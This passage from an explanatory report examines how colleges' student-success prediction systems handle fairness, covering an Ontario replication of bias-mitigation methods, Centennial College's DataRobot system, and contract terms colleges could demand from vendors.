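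Most of the six methods also differ from their published versions. GetFair normally adjusts a model's settings as well as its cut-off, and decoupled classifiers normally learn from all the inputs rather than a single score. Conformal prediction was designed to make predictions equally reliable across groups, not to equalise how many people are selected from each group.

The difference matters most for bias mitigation post-processing. In the original method, described in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018), the user names the disadvantaged group in advance. The software runs the real model with a person's group switched to see whether the prediction changes, and the size of the measured gap determines how many predictions to change. The Ontario team replaced the real model with a simple substitute, chose the group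 by size and used a fixed percentile. The harm to international students resulted from these choices, so it doesn't show how the published method would perform.

Other conclusions do not depend on the replica or the adaptations. A TPR based on 18 people is too uncertain to guide a correction at any college. The impossibility results prove that no method can satisfy every fairness criterion at once, because completion rates differ between groups. Any college can close a gap in TPR by predicting that every student will succeed, but the system would then flag nobody for advisers to help.

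### How closed the system was

The college had more control over its system than the experiment allowed, so the experiment's restriction to outputs better fits a college that buys a finished product. *This is not a data problem* (McConvey and Guha, 2024) draws on interviews with 33 people at the college, Centennial College in Toronto, where McConvey was a full-time employee. The college had bought DataRobot, a platform that builds models automatically, and used it to make its own early warning system. Its data scientist chose the outcome to predict and which inputs to include, but could see little of how the platform selected and trained the model.

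DataRobot's current documentation, *Bias and Fairness*, describes fairness metrics for up to ten protected features, along with reweighing and a form of reject option classification. Mitigation works on one feature at a time, and the reject option needs at least two groups with 100 people each. The version the college used when its system went live in 2022–23 may not have had these functions. If it did, the college could have tried reweighing without asking the vendor for anything.

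Unclear responsibility was a bigger obstacle than lack of access. The data team had no process for checking the model for bias, but a director on the advising team trusted that the data team was checking it. The data scientist would tell the interviewers only that the model was right more than half the time.

### What to ask for in a contract

McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that set limits on disparities, with remedies if the vendor exceeds them. They also want vendors to disclose the make-up of the training data and the reasons for choosing each input, to share regular audits with student representatives, and to let colleges have the model retrained when their circumstances change. Student boards would have authority over the fairness criteria.

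The problems in the Ontario study suggest some more specific terms.

| Contract term | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Each student's score as well as a risk category | Advisers at Centennial saw only red, yellow or green, which hides whether a case is borderline |
| Separate labels for transfer, withdrawal and failure | A student who moves to a university may need no help |
| Both error rates for each group, with the number of people, on the college's own past students | A percentage alone can hide a group of 18 |
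| Control over how many students the system flags | The college knows how many its advisers can see |
| Permission to submit test records with one detail changed | The method by Lohia and colleagues needs this access but not the model's code |
| A record of each flag and the help that followed | Without it, the college cannot tell whether flags help anyone |

Colleges already ask vendors for fairness in general terms. The *Predictive Analytics Software RFP* (2022), a request for proposals from Colby Community College in Kansas, sought software that would predict whether students would stay enrolled and improve "equitable student success outcomes". To make that aim enforceable, a contract would have to name the groups to compare, the error rate and the largest acceptable gap between them. The RFP gave vendors 17 days to reply, which is too short for much testing on a college's own records,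 so a college could require a trial from shortlisted vendors before it signs.

Vendors may refuse, and a small college has little bargaining power. New America's *Choosing a Predictive Analytics Vendor*, a guide for colleges, warns that some vendors consider their models and algorithms proprietary. McConvey and colleagues point out that audit rights are of little use to a college without staff who can do an audit. A college can more realistically ask for error rates by group, because the vendor can supply them without revealing how the model works. A college that keeps its old scores can also calculate these rates itself once it knows which students completed, as long as someone there is assigned to do it.
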